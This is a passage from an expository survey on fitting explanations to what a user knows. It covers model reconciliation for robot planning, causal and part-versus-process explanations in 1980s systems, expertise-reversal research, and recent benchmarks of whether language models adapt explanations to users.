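A robot that explains its whole plan in advance may give the user more than she can keep in mind. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) split the explanation into parts and give each one just before the step that needs it. In their example, when a voice assistant suggests instant coffee to a man, it mentions that he is out of coffee beans, and when it tells him to call a taxi, it mentions that his car has broken down.

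The parts can interfere with one another, just as learning about the lift can undo the explanation about the corridor. One version of the method therefore checks that later parts won't make earlier steps look wrong. Another explains only the next step, on the assumption that a busy person won't reconsider earlier ones. Because several plans may be equally good, a third version gives an explanation only if the robot's steps so far don't fit any of them.

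Zakershahrak and colleagues tested the method with a simulated Mars rover. Participants supervised the rover while also solving spatial puzzles, and marked any action they found questionable. They didn't know, for instance, that the rover's storage was limited or that it had to calibrate its camera. The researchers had made two of the rover's 30 actions random.

| How the rover explained | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
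|---|---|---|
| Minimally complete explanation, all at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| The same explanation, split up at random | 75% | 8.8 |
| Parts timed to the plan (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

Random splitting made things worse, so giving people less at a time doesn't fully explain the advantage. The results cover only 94 of the 150 people recruited, because the researchers excluded those who had missed the planted actions. One of the three versions also gave three facts instead of five, so it differed in more than timing.

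### When the robot isn't sure what the user knows

So far, the robot has known exactly what the user believes. The 2017 paper assumes this to focus on the explanations, but acknowledges that a real robot would have to learn the user's model. Vasileiou and Yeoh warn in *PLEASE* that the system is likely to be fairly uncertain about that model, and that wrong assumptions about it can make explanations incoherent.

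One response is to consider several possible user models. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the employee has already heard of the lift. If she hasn't, *a* is enough, and if she has, she needs *a* and *c*. The robot can therefore say both *a* and *c*, which is enough in either case.

This is the same as the monotonic explanation, because a monotonic explanation has to work whichever of the remaining differences the user learns later, and so it also works if she already knew some of them. If a robot starts from its lowest estimate of what she knows and gives a monotonic explanation, the explanation will still work if she knows more. It can fail if she holds a false belief that the robot didn't account for. For example, if she thinks the lobby is closed on Fridays, neither *a* nor *c* will explain the robot's Friday route to her.

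*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) covers this kind of uncertainty and describes two other approaches. A system can assume a prototypical user, much as Rich's system did with stereotypes, or it can do without a user model and learn from people's labels, as the warehouse robot did.

Another option is to represent the user's beliefs as statements in logic. This extends the method beyond plans to any conclusion that follows from a set of facts, including a loan refusal. It also provides a different way to search, which *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* uses. Suppose the office system holds these three statements:

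1. Builders have blocked the corridor.
2. If the corridor is blocked, the robot takes the lobby.
3. If the corridor is blocked, the post arrives late.

To explain why the robot takes the lobby, the system adds the claim that the robot doesn't, which makes its statements contradict one another. Dropping either statement 1 or statement 2 would remove the contradiction, but dropping statement 3 would not. An explanation has to include at least one statement from every such repair, so it consists of statements 1 and 2. In larger cases, a repair may involve dropping several statements. The system then looks for the smallest set that includes at least one statement from each repair, which is a form of the coverage problem.

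The same paper then allows for degrees of belief. Each statement in the user model gets a weight, and a possible world becomes more probable the greater the total weight of the statements that are true in it:

*P*(world) ∝ exp(sum of the weights of the statements true in that world).

Let *φ* be the explanandum, *E*⁺ the statements to add and *E*⁻ the belief to withdraw. An explanation must meet two conditions:

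- *P*(*φ* | *E*⁺) > *P*(*φ*): the added statements make the explanandum more probable to the user.
- *P*(*E*⁺ | not *E*⁻) > *P*(*E*⁺): giving up the old belief makes the added statements more probable to her.

The paper illustrates this with letters, but the same numbers fit the office. Suppose the employee is fairly sure that the caretaker is in today, and equally sure that he never lets anyone block the corridor while he is there. She gives the lobby a 50% chance of being the best route. The robot knows that the caretaker is in, that the corridor is blocked anyway, and that this makes the lobby best. If she accepts that the corridor is blocked and that this makes the lobby best, the probability rises to 100%. But she initially sees only about a 10% chance that both facts are true, so she may well not accept them. If she first gives up her belief that the caretaker never lets anyone block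 the corridor, that chance rises to 50%. The robot should therefore say something like "The corridor is blocked, even though the caretaker is in."

To compare explanations, the paper adds two quantities. One is the explanatory gain, which measures how much an explanation raises the probability of the explanandum:

gain = log₂ [*P*(*φ* | *E*⁺) / *P*(*φ*)].

The second term is the probability of the explanation itself, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. Including it answers Chajewska and Halpern's objection that Gärdenfors's measure ignored how likely an explanation was to be true. When the probabilities are the user's, though, this term favours whatever she already finds plausible. The danger is limited because the system may add only statements that are true according to its own facts.

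The probabilistic version still needs an estimate of the user's beliefs, with a weight for each. It also assumes that the user and the system describe the world with the same set of basic statements.

### Letting the user answer back

If the robot can talk with the employee, it can start with *a* and wait. If she asks, "Why not the lift?", it learns that she knows *b* and can reply with *c*. If she doesn't ask, she has heard only one statement, though she may still be puzzled when she finds the lift next week. *Model Reconciliation & Its Application in xAI* (Son, 2023) similarly assigns one-shot explanations to robots that know both models and dialogue to robots that know only their own.

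A system can also use the user's questions in place of a user model. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, the user's question becomes an extra constraint on the planning problem. When the employee asks why the robot didn't take the corridor, the system plans again with the corridor as a requirement. In this case, it would find no plan. If the corridor were only crowded, it might find one that took 11 minutes, which she could compare with the original. This method doesn't require a model of her beliefs, but it also doesn't reveal whether she has a false belief that will puzzle her again.

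Sometimes no plan can achieve the task, so there is no plan to explain. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) deals with such tasks in systems that combine separate steps with continuous quantities such as a water level. Its method reconciles the two models path by path. For each path, it looks for a set of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one of them were removed. These constraints show the user why that path fails.

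A user may also lack facts about the people who designed a system. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) extends model reconciliation to include the designer's goals. For example, if a designer made the office robot prefer the lobby so that visitors would see it, an employee with a perfect map of the building would still not understand its route without knowing that goal.

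All these methods treat the system's model as correct, but a robot's model is often wrong because of sensor errors. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that users with severe motor impairments can correct. The robot doesn't store a model of the user's beliefs. When a user asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", the question suggests that she thinks the robot can see such a cup. A language model identifies the object and action in the question and compares them with the robot's records to find where her model differs from the robot's.

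| What the user assumes | Example | What the robot explains |
|---|---|---|
| It knows this kind of object | A pineapple | It doesn't know what a pineapple is |
| It can see the object now | A purple mug | It can't find one in the scene |
| It can perform the action | Cutting an apple | It has no training in cutting |
| It can perform the action now | Pouring into a mug | It must grasp the thermos first |
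| It can't do something | Grasping an apple | It can |

The user can then disagree. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system updates its record. If the system has missed an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

Besch and colleagues ran 40 test episodes three times each. The system gave the right explanation every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79% of the time when an action wasn't yet possible. Its suggestions for fixing a problem were right 78% of the time. Many of the wrong explanations came from odd names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy in explaining why an action wasn't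 yet possible from 79% to 92%. A similar model that was given only the camera image and the question, without the robot's records, did much worse.

One of the researchers and the language model both rated the answers. Their ratings agreed closely, but the model was rating its own output, and nobody has yet tested whether the explanations help users. The system explains only why the robot can't do something. It can't explain to the employee why the lobby is the best route, because Besch and colleagues leave explanations of optimal plans to future work.

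### Users who have the facts but can't work out the answer

Model reconciliation stops once the user's model contains the right facts. The 2017 paper assumes that the user can then find the best plan as well as the planner can. This is reasonable in a building with three routes, but in one with 60 doors, the employee could know the state of every door and still be unable to tell whether any route takes less than 8 minutes.

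The 2018 game gave some evidence of this problem. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map. The researchers attributed this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners.

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, call the difference an inferential capability gap. They address it by giving the user a simpler problem in which the answer is easier to see. In their example, a robot chef says it can't bake a cake. Its full model includes its arm movements and the chance that something slips. But even if its arm could reach everything and nothing ever slipped, it would still fail, because it has no whisk to make the batter. The robot can therefore leave out the arm and the slips, and describe an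 attempt that fails at the mixing step.

A simplification has to be safe, meaning that any limit in the simple model also holds in the real one. The chef's simplifications are safe because they only make its task easier, so if it can't bake a cake under ideal conditions, it can't bake one in a real kitchen either. The office robot could use the same method to save the employee from thinking about 60 doors. It could say, "Even if every other door were open, the shortest way without the corridor or the lift would take 8 minutes."

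Sreedharan and colleagues use four kinds of simplification:

- They drop facts that the answer doesn't depend on.
- They let the user suppose that chance events turn out however she likes.
- They replace the goal with an earlier step that any solution must include.
- They remove actions that can't contribute to that step.

The search starts with a model containing only the facts in the goal and adds facts until the claim to be explained holds.

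In an online study, participants read an explanation of why a trip to board a flight couldn't take less than an hour, then had to work out how to speed it up. Each of the six versions went to 30 people. The table leaves out anyone who ran out of time or failed a check that they had read the instructions.

| Version | Length in characters | At least one correct answer | Average time, if correct | Satisfied |
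|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 22 of 27 | 238 s | 85% |
| Chance events left in | 1,805 | 23 of 27 | 281 s | 81% |
| Unhelpful actions left in | 2,274 | 24 of 27 | 370 s | 81% |
| Full goal kept | 2,429 | 17 of 24 | 249 s | 67% |
| Unneeded facts left in | 3,211 | 20 of 24 | 300 s | 67% |
| No simplification | 4,596 | 18 of 21 | 394 s | 90% |

Simplifying the model clearly saved time, but its effect on accuracy is harder to judge. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that fewer people answered correctly with the full model (18) than with the simplest one (22). As a share of those in the table, though, slightly more people answered correctly with the full model, 86% against 81%. The two comparisons differ because nine people dropped out of the count with the full model and only three with the simplest one. If they dropped out because the text was too long, simplifying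 helped more people reach the answer, though it may not have helped those who would have finished anyway.

People took longer when the text included unhelpful actions than when it included unneeded facts, even though the text with unneeded facts was about 40% longer. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the times. An unhelpful action may take longer because the reader has to try it out before dismissing it. The full model satisfied the most people, perhaps because a long explanation looks thorough.

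The study assumed that every participant knew nothing about the system's model, so it didn't have to decide which facts to leave out as already known. Sreedharan and colleagues leave that for future work. A system that combined the two methods would have to choose facts that are new to the user and that she can reason with, but the facts that meet one condition may not meet the other. For the employee, "the corridor and the lift are closed" is the shortest list of what she lacks, but if she can't work out the other routes in her head, she also needs to be told that none of them is faster.

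## Does a knowledgeable user need a shorter explanation or a different one?

In model reconciliation, a user who knows more usually gets a shorter explanation because it has fewer gaps to fill. Two programs from the 1980s treated expertise differently. One varied how much detail it gave about a chain of causes, and the other varied the kind of information it gave.

### More detail or less

MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, recommended a pair of antibiotics for one serious infection. Its rule didn't include the fact that the two drugs work better together, which experts know but a novice may need to hear. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe describe a prototype that stores such causes and selects which ones to include in an explanation.

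Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. Each concept has a complexity score, and the program mentions those between the user's level and two points above it. It skips simpler concepts as obvious and more complex ones as too detailed. Regardless of complexity, it includes both ends of the causal chain and any concept whose importance score is at least two points above the user's level. The main example is how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. Wallis and Shortliffe give the answers for levels 3 and 6, and the last column applies their rules to level 8.

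| Link in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More cyclic AMP, a chemical messenger | 9 | 1 | – | – | Yes |
| More active osteoclasts, cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | – | Yes | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | Yes | – |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | – |
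| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | – | Yes | – |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The user at level 3 gets two statements, that the glands raise the calcium in the blood and that this causes the stones, while the user at level 6 gets five. The answer gets longer at first as expertise increases because the program assumes that people who know more can also take in more. Above level 6, it gets shorter again. At level 8, it no longer mentions calcium, and at level 10 it would contain only the statement that overactive glands cause kidney stones, which the user already said in her question.

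The program also scores the links between concepts. If a link is too complex for the user, the program adds a short note on how one thing causes the other. This helps someone who knows both facts but not that one caused the other, a case that Halpern and Pearl's condition EX4 handles badly.

Wallis and Shortliffe set the scores by hand and report no tests with users. Their method also gives everyone the same kind of explanation, a chain of causes.

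### Parts or process

In *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise*, Paris (1988) questioned whether descriptions should vary only in their level of detail. She compared descriptions of devices in adult encyclopedias with those in junior encyclopedias and school textbooks, and a Chevrolet manual for professional mechanics with a car manual for novices. Most of the texts for knowledgeable readers listed an object's parts and their properties, while those for novices mainly described the process by which it works. Two encyclopedia entries on the telephone show the difference.

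| | *Collier's Encyclopedia* (1962) | *Britannica Junior* (1963) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The handset has a receiver and a transmitter in one housing | Someone speaks, and the sound waves make a metal disc vibrate |
| Transmitter | A diaphragm clamped at its edge, an air chamber, and a chamber of carbon granules | The disc presses the carbon grains together, so more current gets through, then springs back, so less does |
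| Receiver | A ring-shaped magnet system around a coil, and a dome-shaped fabric diaphragm | The changing current makes a magnet pull on an iron disc more or less strongly, so the disc vibrates |

Neither entry is a shortened version of the other. The junior entry leaves out the shape of the magnet, and the adult entry doesn't explain step by step how a voice produces a varying current. The contrast isn't absolute, since Paris split the *Collier's* passage into 13 pieces and classed five of them as statements of cause and effect.

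She explains the pattern by what readers can infer. An expert who reads a list of parts can work out how they operate together, so describing the process would tell the expert something already inferable, which Grice's maxims discourage. A novice can't infer the process from the parts and might finish the list without knowing how a telephone transmits a voice.

The texts Paris studied show that writers have two ways to describe a device, but she didn't test whether readers understand the one she matched them with better than the other. The writers may also have been responding to readers' age rather than their expertise, since junior encyclopedias are for children, and an adult who looks up "telephone" may know no more about telephones than a child does. Paris points out that an encyclopedia gives everyone the same entry whatever their purpose, so readers' goals shouldn't explain the difference.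 This doesn't apply to the car manuals, because a mechanic may want a list of parts in order to replace one.

### Mixing the two

Many people know some devices and not others. Paris's program, TAILOR, therefore keeps a list of the objects a user knows and the basic concepts she understands, such as electricity. It starts by describing an object's parts if she knows the object, its general type, or at least half of the parts that matter to how it works. Otherwise, it starts by tracing the process by which the object works. For each part, it checks whether she knows that part or its general type, and chooses again between describing parts and tracing the process.

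In Paris's example, the user understands electricity and loudspeakers but not microphones. A telephone's two main working parts are a transmitter, which is a kind of microphone, and a receiver, which is a kind of loudspeaker. The user knows one of the two, so TAILOR starts by listing the parts. When it gets to the transmitter, it switches to describing the process, in which speech sends sound waves against a diaphragm, the diaphragm vibrates, and the vibration varies the current. It then returns to the parts and covers the receiver in one sentence: "The receiver is a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm."

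Human writers also mix descriptions of parts with explanations of how things work. Paris found an encyclopedia of chemical technology entry on infrared spectrometers that describes the instrument part by part and then explains how its heat detector works. Switching between the two also lets TAILOR produce more varied texts than a few fixed levels of expertise would. For a pulse telephone with three important parts, the program can write eight versions that start from the parts.

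The "at least half" rule is a guess, and Paris says that finding the exact conditions for switching would require psychological studies. Someone may know what every part does without seeing how the parts work together. Pattabhiraman's *User Modeling in Text Generation*, a review of Paris's later book, points out that TAILOR also assumes the user doesn't know anything missing from its list of what the user knows. If the list is incomplete, TAILOR will explain processes to people who already understand them.

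### When guidance gets in an expert's way

Teaching research has found that guidance that helps novices can make more knowledgeable learners do worse. The educational psychologist Slava Kalyuga and his colleagues call this the "expertise reversal effect". The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* attributes it to the limits of working memory. A worked example saves a novice from searching for a method, but an expert already has one, and comparing it with the example gives her extra work.

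The overview cites an experiment by Oksa and colleagues in which people read difficult passages from Shakespeare with or without explanatory notes. Readers new to the plays understood more with the notes, while Shakespeare experts understood more without them.

In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers from Learning and the Brain. Learners who knew little did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those who already knew a lot did better with less, by 0.428. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies looked at primary schools.

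These figures can go into the omission rule, which is to leave a fact out when the chance that the user knows it exceeds *G* / (*G* + *R*). If too little support reduces a novice's learning by 0.505 and too much reduces a knowledgeable learner's by 0.428, the threshold is 0.505 / (0.505 + 0.428), or 0.54. A teacher should therefore give less support when they think the chance that a student knows the subject well is above 0.54. The threshold for a single fact in a letter should be higher, because a reader can skip a sentence more easily than a student can ignore a method of teaching.

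Not every study finds a reversal. *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* compared arithmetic problems that had visual aids with text-based versions, looking separately at the strongest and weakest quarters of the children. On the easier problems, the strongest averaged 9.0 out of 10 with the aids and 9.5 without. The aids seemed to affect the two groups differently on these problems, but the researchers attribute this to the strongest children being so close to full marks. The aids did not appear to affect the groups differently in scores on harder problems or in answering times.

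In other experiments, help simply made no difference to experts. *Exploring the pretraining effect in learning classical Chinese reading skills* describes studies in electrical engineering and spreadsheet use in which introductory material helped beginners but not experienced learners. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* calls the findings on expertise reversal contradictory and cites a study in which worked examples were particularly effective for students who already knew more.

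Most of this research varied how much support learners got, which is not the same as repeating facts they already knew. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, a review that comes closer to testing repetition, found that presenting the same content twice hinders people who already know the subject, but it could draw on only four studies. The research gives a system good reason not to take an expert through every step of a method she has mastered, but little reason to avoid mentioning a fact she knows.

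### Known facts as starting points

TAILOR's sentence about the receiver mentions a loudspeaker, which the user already knows about. Without that word, the program would have to explain how a varying current becomes sound. Mentioning something the user knows can therefore shorten an explanation, if the explainer uses it to introduce something new.

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, treat explaining as a search for a concept that the explainer and listener share. They represent the explainer's knowledge as a network of concepts. To explain a new concept, she has to find one that the listener already knows and show how the two connect. She doesn't know in advance which concepts they share, so she tries them one at a time.

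In the simplest version, every concept connects to every other. If the explainer has *N* concepts and the listener shares *K* of them, not including the one to be explained, the expected number of attempts is

*N* / (*K* + 1).

An explainer who knows 300 concepts needs 100 attempts on average if she shares two of them with the user, 30 if she shares nine, and 10 if she shares 29. If she knew twice as many concepts but shared no more of them, she would need twice as many attempts.

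Every attempt takes time, and every failure suggests that they share less than she thought. Suppose she starts by considering every amount of shared knowledge equally likely. Her first attempt then has a one-in-two chance of success, but if it fails, the chance for the next falls to about one in three. At some point giving up makes sense, even though a shared concept may exist.

Truong and colleagues describe an engineer explaining a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to a doctor. A good place to start would be why people seek second opinions, which the doctor already knows, but the engineer may begin with the mathematics and run out of time.

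A user model could shorten this search by showing the engineer what the doctor knows. But if the engineer used it only to decide what to leave out, she would drop second opinions from the explanation because the doctor already knows about them. So before a system removes a known fact, it needs to check whether that fact would help introduce a new one.

Truong and colleagues have no data from people, and their model makes explaining easier than it really is. The model's listener accepts any chain of connections, however long, so a distant starting point works as well as a close one. A real doctor would probably lose track of a long chain. The model gives a reason to find shared knowledge, but no way to choose which of several known facts to use.

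### Reminding people of what they know

A known fact can also serve as a reminder, as in Walker's Walnut Street example. *Discourse and Deliberation* (Walker, 1994) gives another example, in which people were discussing which Indian restaurant to go to and someone said, "Listen to Ramesh. He's Indian," although everyone there knew that he was.

In a call to the personal finance programme, the host suggested that a caller spread her savings out, because all her certificates ran for six months. They then spent 14 utterances on retirement accounts. When the host came back to the certificates, he repeated the advice and the fact that they all ran for six months, then added that he didn't like putting all his eggs in one basket. The caller needed the repeated fact to see how the proverb applied to her.

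Walker also found that when speakers in the calls spelled out a conclusion that followed from earlier remarks, those remarks had come up within the last two turns in 24 of 32 cases (75%). When speakers only paraphrased an earlier remark, it had come up that recently in 43 of 82 cases (52%). This fits her view that people draw conclusions mostly from what is fresh in their minds.

To test when reminders help, Walker simulated pairs of agents furnishing a two-room house. Each piece of furniture was worth a number of points, and both agents knew all the values from the start. In some pairs, the agents only proposed pieces. In others, they reminded their partner of a piece's value before proposing it, for example by saying that the green rug was worth 56.

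The agents stored facts at points in a three-dimensional grid and could use only those within a certain distance of their current position. Walker varied this distance from 1, where an agent could reach very little, to 16, where it could reach everything it knew. A pair's score was the value of its furniture minus penalties for sending messages, drawing inferences and searching memory. She ran 100 dialogues for each way of talking at each distance.

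| Situation | Cost of a message | Cost of a memory search step | Effect of repeating known values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only have to agree on the furniture | 1 | 0 | Worse at memory settings 3 to 5 |
| Agents only have to agree on the furniture | 1 | 0.01 | Better at 3 and above |
| Agents only have to agree on the furniture | 10 | 0 | Worse at 1 to 5 |
| Agents must also agree on the reasons | 10 | 0 | Better at 3 to 11 |

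Repetition could do harm when memory was very limited, because it left agents unable to recall other furniture. It helped when searching memory took effort, because the other agent didn't have to search for the value when deciding. It helped most reliably when the agents had to agree on the reasons for their choices. Walker was surprised that this held even with a 10-point penalty for every extra message.

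An explanation resembles the task where agents must agree on reasons, because the user has to understand why something happened as well as accept that it did. The result therefore gives some support for reminding users of facts they already know, but the simulation's design also favoured reminders. The agents repeated only the fact that the decision depended on, and redundant statements carried no social penalty, whereas they do in Chandra and colleagues' model.

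A system can limit that drawback by mentioning a known fact without explaining it. The bank could write to the applicant, "Your store card counts as a loan, just as your car loan does." This reminds her of two debts she knows about and uses the car loan to correct her mistake about the store card, without explaining what either is. The bank would have more reason to explain how store cards work if she had never had one.

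## Do language models fit their explanations to what users know?

Paris's program TAILOR had a list of what its user knew and rules for using that list. A language model has neither unless a designer adds them, and users who ask for an explanation often don't say what they know. To fit its answer to a user, the model has to infer her knowledge from the conversation, adjust its wording and detail to her level, and leave out what she already knows. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and a model can have one without the others.

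Suppose the bank adds a language model to its website, and someone types, "Why was this application refused?" The model may write well for a first-time borrower when told to, but it can't tell from this question whether the applicant or the loan officer is asking. Even if it infers that the applicant is asking, it may still explain what a car loan is, which she already knows.

### Guessing a user's level

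Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, used exam questions to test how much a model can infer about a user's expertise from a single message. They showed GPT-4o each question five times and asked it to place the person asking on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". With a plain prompt, it answered "unknown" for 28% of the questions in one set and 83% in another, and its answers often changed from one run to the next. In a second test, where each user had an assigned level, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4-Pro got the level right 16 to 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five levels.

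A more capable model wouldn't do much better at judging what a user knows from their question, because the question doesn't contain that information. Paris treated a mention of "the 3 spaced bearings" as a sign of expertise, but Cao and Huang point out that anyone can now paste a technical question from the web into a chatbot.

Their program, PASSING, asks users questions to estimate their level of knowledge. It learned what to ask and how to phrase it by practising on simulated users, who sometimes refused to answer. After an average of 1.2 questions, it identified the correct level for simulated users 77 to 87% of the time and for human participants 56 to 77%. However, each human participant was playing an assigned level, using a sheet that listed what someone at that level would know, and a person playing a novice may reveal ignorance more readily than a real novice. A level is also a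 coarse estimate of what someone knows. PASSING would presumably grade the applicant as a novice whether or not she knew that a store card counts as a loan.

A model might also form an estimate of its user without stating it. In 2024, researchers looked for such an estimate in Llama-2-Chat-13B using probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's internal activity. The probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) then applied a simple classifier to the text of the conversations, without any language model. It did about as well, scoring 97% for education against the probe's 96%. The role-played users' wording revealed their traits, so the probes may have detected only the wording rather than an estimate formed by the model. The model may still form one, but to show this, researchers would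 need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's traits.

*S³-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants that explain science, has a similar weakness. It measures adaptation by whether a judge can guess the learner's academic grade from the dialogue. But the judge also reads the learner's questions, which could reveal the grade even if the assistant ignored it.

An assistant that remembers past conversations has more evidence of what the user knows. In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) had simulated users hold ten short conversations with each model and rate its replies on seven scales. One scale measures how well the depth of an explanation suits the user's background, without over-explaining or unexplained jargon. Models that remembered more facts didn't always get better overall ratings. Qwen3 remembered 43 facts per user with 93% accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 remembered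 17 with 86% accuracy but had a 28% higher overall rating. The overall ratings also cover humour and tone, so they are weak evidence of how well a model fits its explanations to what users know.

Memory is an incomplete user model, because a record that the bank sent the applicant its lending rules doesn't show that she learned them.

### Writing for a stated level

A designer can tell the model who the reader is, or let readers choose how complex the answers are, so that the model doesn't have to guess. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) built a chat interface with a slider for five levels of complexity, from college student to senior researcher. Of the 16 people who tried it, 13 valued the control. When using an ordinary chat interface, seven of them typed instructions about how complex the answers should be.

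Panigrahi and August then had models write all five versions of the answers to 98 scientific questions. They expected each version to be longer than the one below it and to contain more jargon and more separate facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on jargon, but the share of unfamiliar words in its answers rose at every step for only 46% of the questions. This is a strict test, because one wrong step out of four counts as a failure. Most models did little better than chance at the higher levels, written for readers such as postdoctoral and senior researchers.

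The models had much less trouble with length. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote a longer answer at every step for 99% of the questions. The test counts this as a success, on the assumption that answers should get longer as readers become more expert. A model that gave a senior researcher a short answer because she already knew the background would lose marks, although Wallis and Shortliffe's program did that for its most expert users. A high score would show that a model can change its style for an audience, but not that it leaves out what the audience knows.

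A study of film recommendations found a similar result. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why a system had suggested a film, sometimes telling it either that the user was a layperson or that the user understood recommender systems. The model avoided jargon for laypeople, but for knowledgeable users it often mentioned algorithms, knowledge graphs or "collaborative filtering" (using the tastes of similar viewers).

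The model's vocabulary followed the instructions, but its facts were less reliable. When the prompt didn't include the user's tastes, the model invented some. The 216 people who rated a selection of the explanations gave the highest average score to a lay version written without information about the user's tastes or the system's reasons. They didn't see the versions for knowledgeable users, so the study can't show whether those suited anyone.

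### KnowSim's simulated learners

Lee and colleagues built KnowSim, released in August 2026, to test whether assistants adapt what they say as a user's knowledge changes during a conversation. For each question, a language model breaks a reference answer into information units, usually 10 to 30, each an idea that takes two to four sentences to explain. The units form a graph that shows which ones a person has to understand first. For example, the applicant has to know that her store card counts before she can understand that she has three loans.

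A simulated user's knowledge of each unit is in one of four states. The table shows the mix of states users start with and how much mental load a unit adds when it comes up.

| State | Novice | Intermediate | Advanced | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 50% | 10% | 0% | 1.75 |
| Struggling | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Partial understanding | 10% | 15% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Knows well | 10% | 55% | 80% | 0.35 |

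After each reply, a language model judges how well the assistant explained each unit, and fixed rules update the user's knowledge:

- A proper explanation moves a unit up one state. A passing mention can only move it from unaware to struggling.
- A unit can't rise above "struggling" until the user has at least a partial understanding of everything it depends on.
- If the total load exceeds the user's capacity, she absorbs less.
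- She never forgets anything.

Capacity is 55% of the number of units, so it is 11 for a question with 20 units. Above that, KnowSim multiplies the user's progress by

1 / (1 + ((load − capacity) / capacity)²).

Suppose a reply explains ten units. A novice who is unaware of all ten has a load of 17.5 and makes only 74% of her usual progress. An advanced user who knows all ten has a load of 3.5, which she can easily manage, but she learns nothing.

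KnowSim calculates three measures from these changes. *Knowledge gain* is the total number of steps upward, so a unit that goes from "unaware" to "knows well" adds three. *Cognitive overload* is the average load as a share of capacity, capped at 1. *Delivery calibration* combines two shares: how many of the explained units moved the user forward, and how many of the units she was ready to learn did so. An assistant can't score well by explaining everything, because that lowers the first share, or by explaining very little, because that lowers the second.

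### Checking the simulation against people

Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations from 235 people to see whether KnowSim's results match people's. They used a short test to sort the participants into the three levels. The participants worked on competition mathematics or asked about a professional field that interested them. Some used three models, while others used one model with three sets of instructions.

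One set of instructions told the model to reassess the user's level at every turn, and to give a novice one new concept at a time and an advanced user only what would resolve her difficulty. These instructions are close to the maxim of quantity. Another set told the model to cover the whole answer and its background, and a third told it to teach mainly by asking questions.

The researchers then compared the conditions in pairs. Where people's results clearly favoured one condition, KnowSim favoured the same one in 27 of 37 comparisons for mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 for the professional questions (74%). Chance agreement would be 50%. Agreement was strongest for novices, at 23 of 25 comparisons across both subjects. For intermediate users in mathematics, it was no better than chance.

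KnowSim predicts fairly well which assistant will suit novices, but less well for other users. Simpler simulations did almost as well on the only measure they shared with KnowSim, a language model's rating of a conversation's overall quality. On this measure, KnowSim agreed with people 77% of the time and a language model playing a user with a fixed profile agreed 73% of the time, a difference of one comparison out of only 22. KnowSim's main advantage is that it can show which units failed to help a user, and why.

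### Too much for novices, too little for experts

Lee and colleagues ran KnowSim with nine models and classified 214,642 explanations of units. For novices, 65% of the explained units were wasted, 37% because they depended on something the user hadn't yet understood and 28% because the user was already overloaded. Only 11% moved the user forward. Advanced users already knew 89% of the explained units well, and 3% moved them forward.

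The 89% is high partly because advanced users in KnowSim start out knowing 80% of the units, so an assistant that picked units at random would mostly repeat what they knew. A good assistant should do much better than random choice, but these did worse and showed no sign of leaving out known material on their own.

KnowSim also counts every explanation of a known unit as redundant, even when it reminds a user of a fact she hasn't connected with the question, as in Walker's radio calls, or uses a known fact to introduce something new, as TAILOR did with the loudspeaker.

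Real users' ratings support the finding about novices more than the one about experts. Lee and colleagues asked participants how well the explanations fitted their level. In mathematics, novices in the two groups gave average scores of 3.4 and 5.0 out of 10, and advanced users gave 5.9 and 6.5. For the professional questions, ratings hardly differed between levels. Advanced users may not mind a redundant explanation much if they can skim it.

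The best model also depends on the user. The table gives each model's rank averaged over KnowSim's three measures and its quality rating, so a model that came first on all four would have an average of 1.

| Model | Novice | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.25 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.25 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
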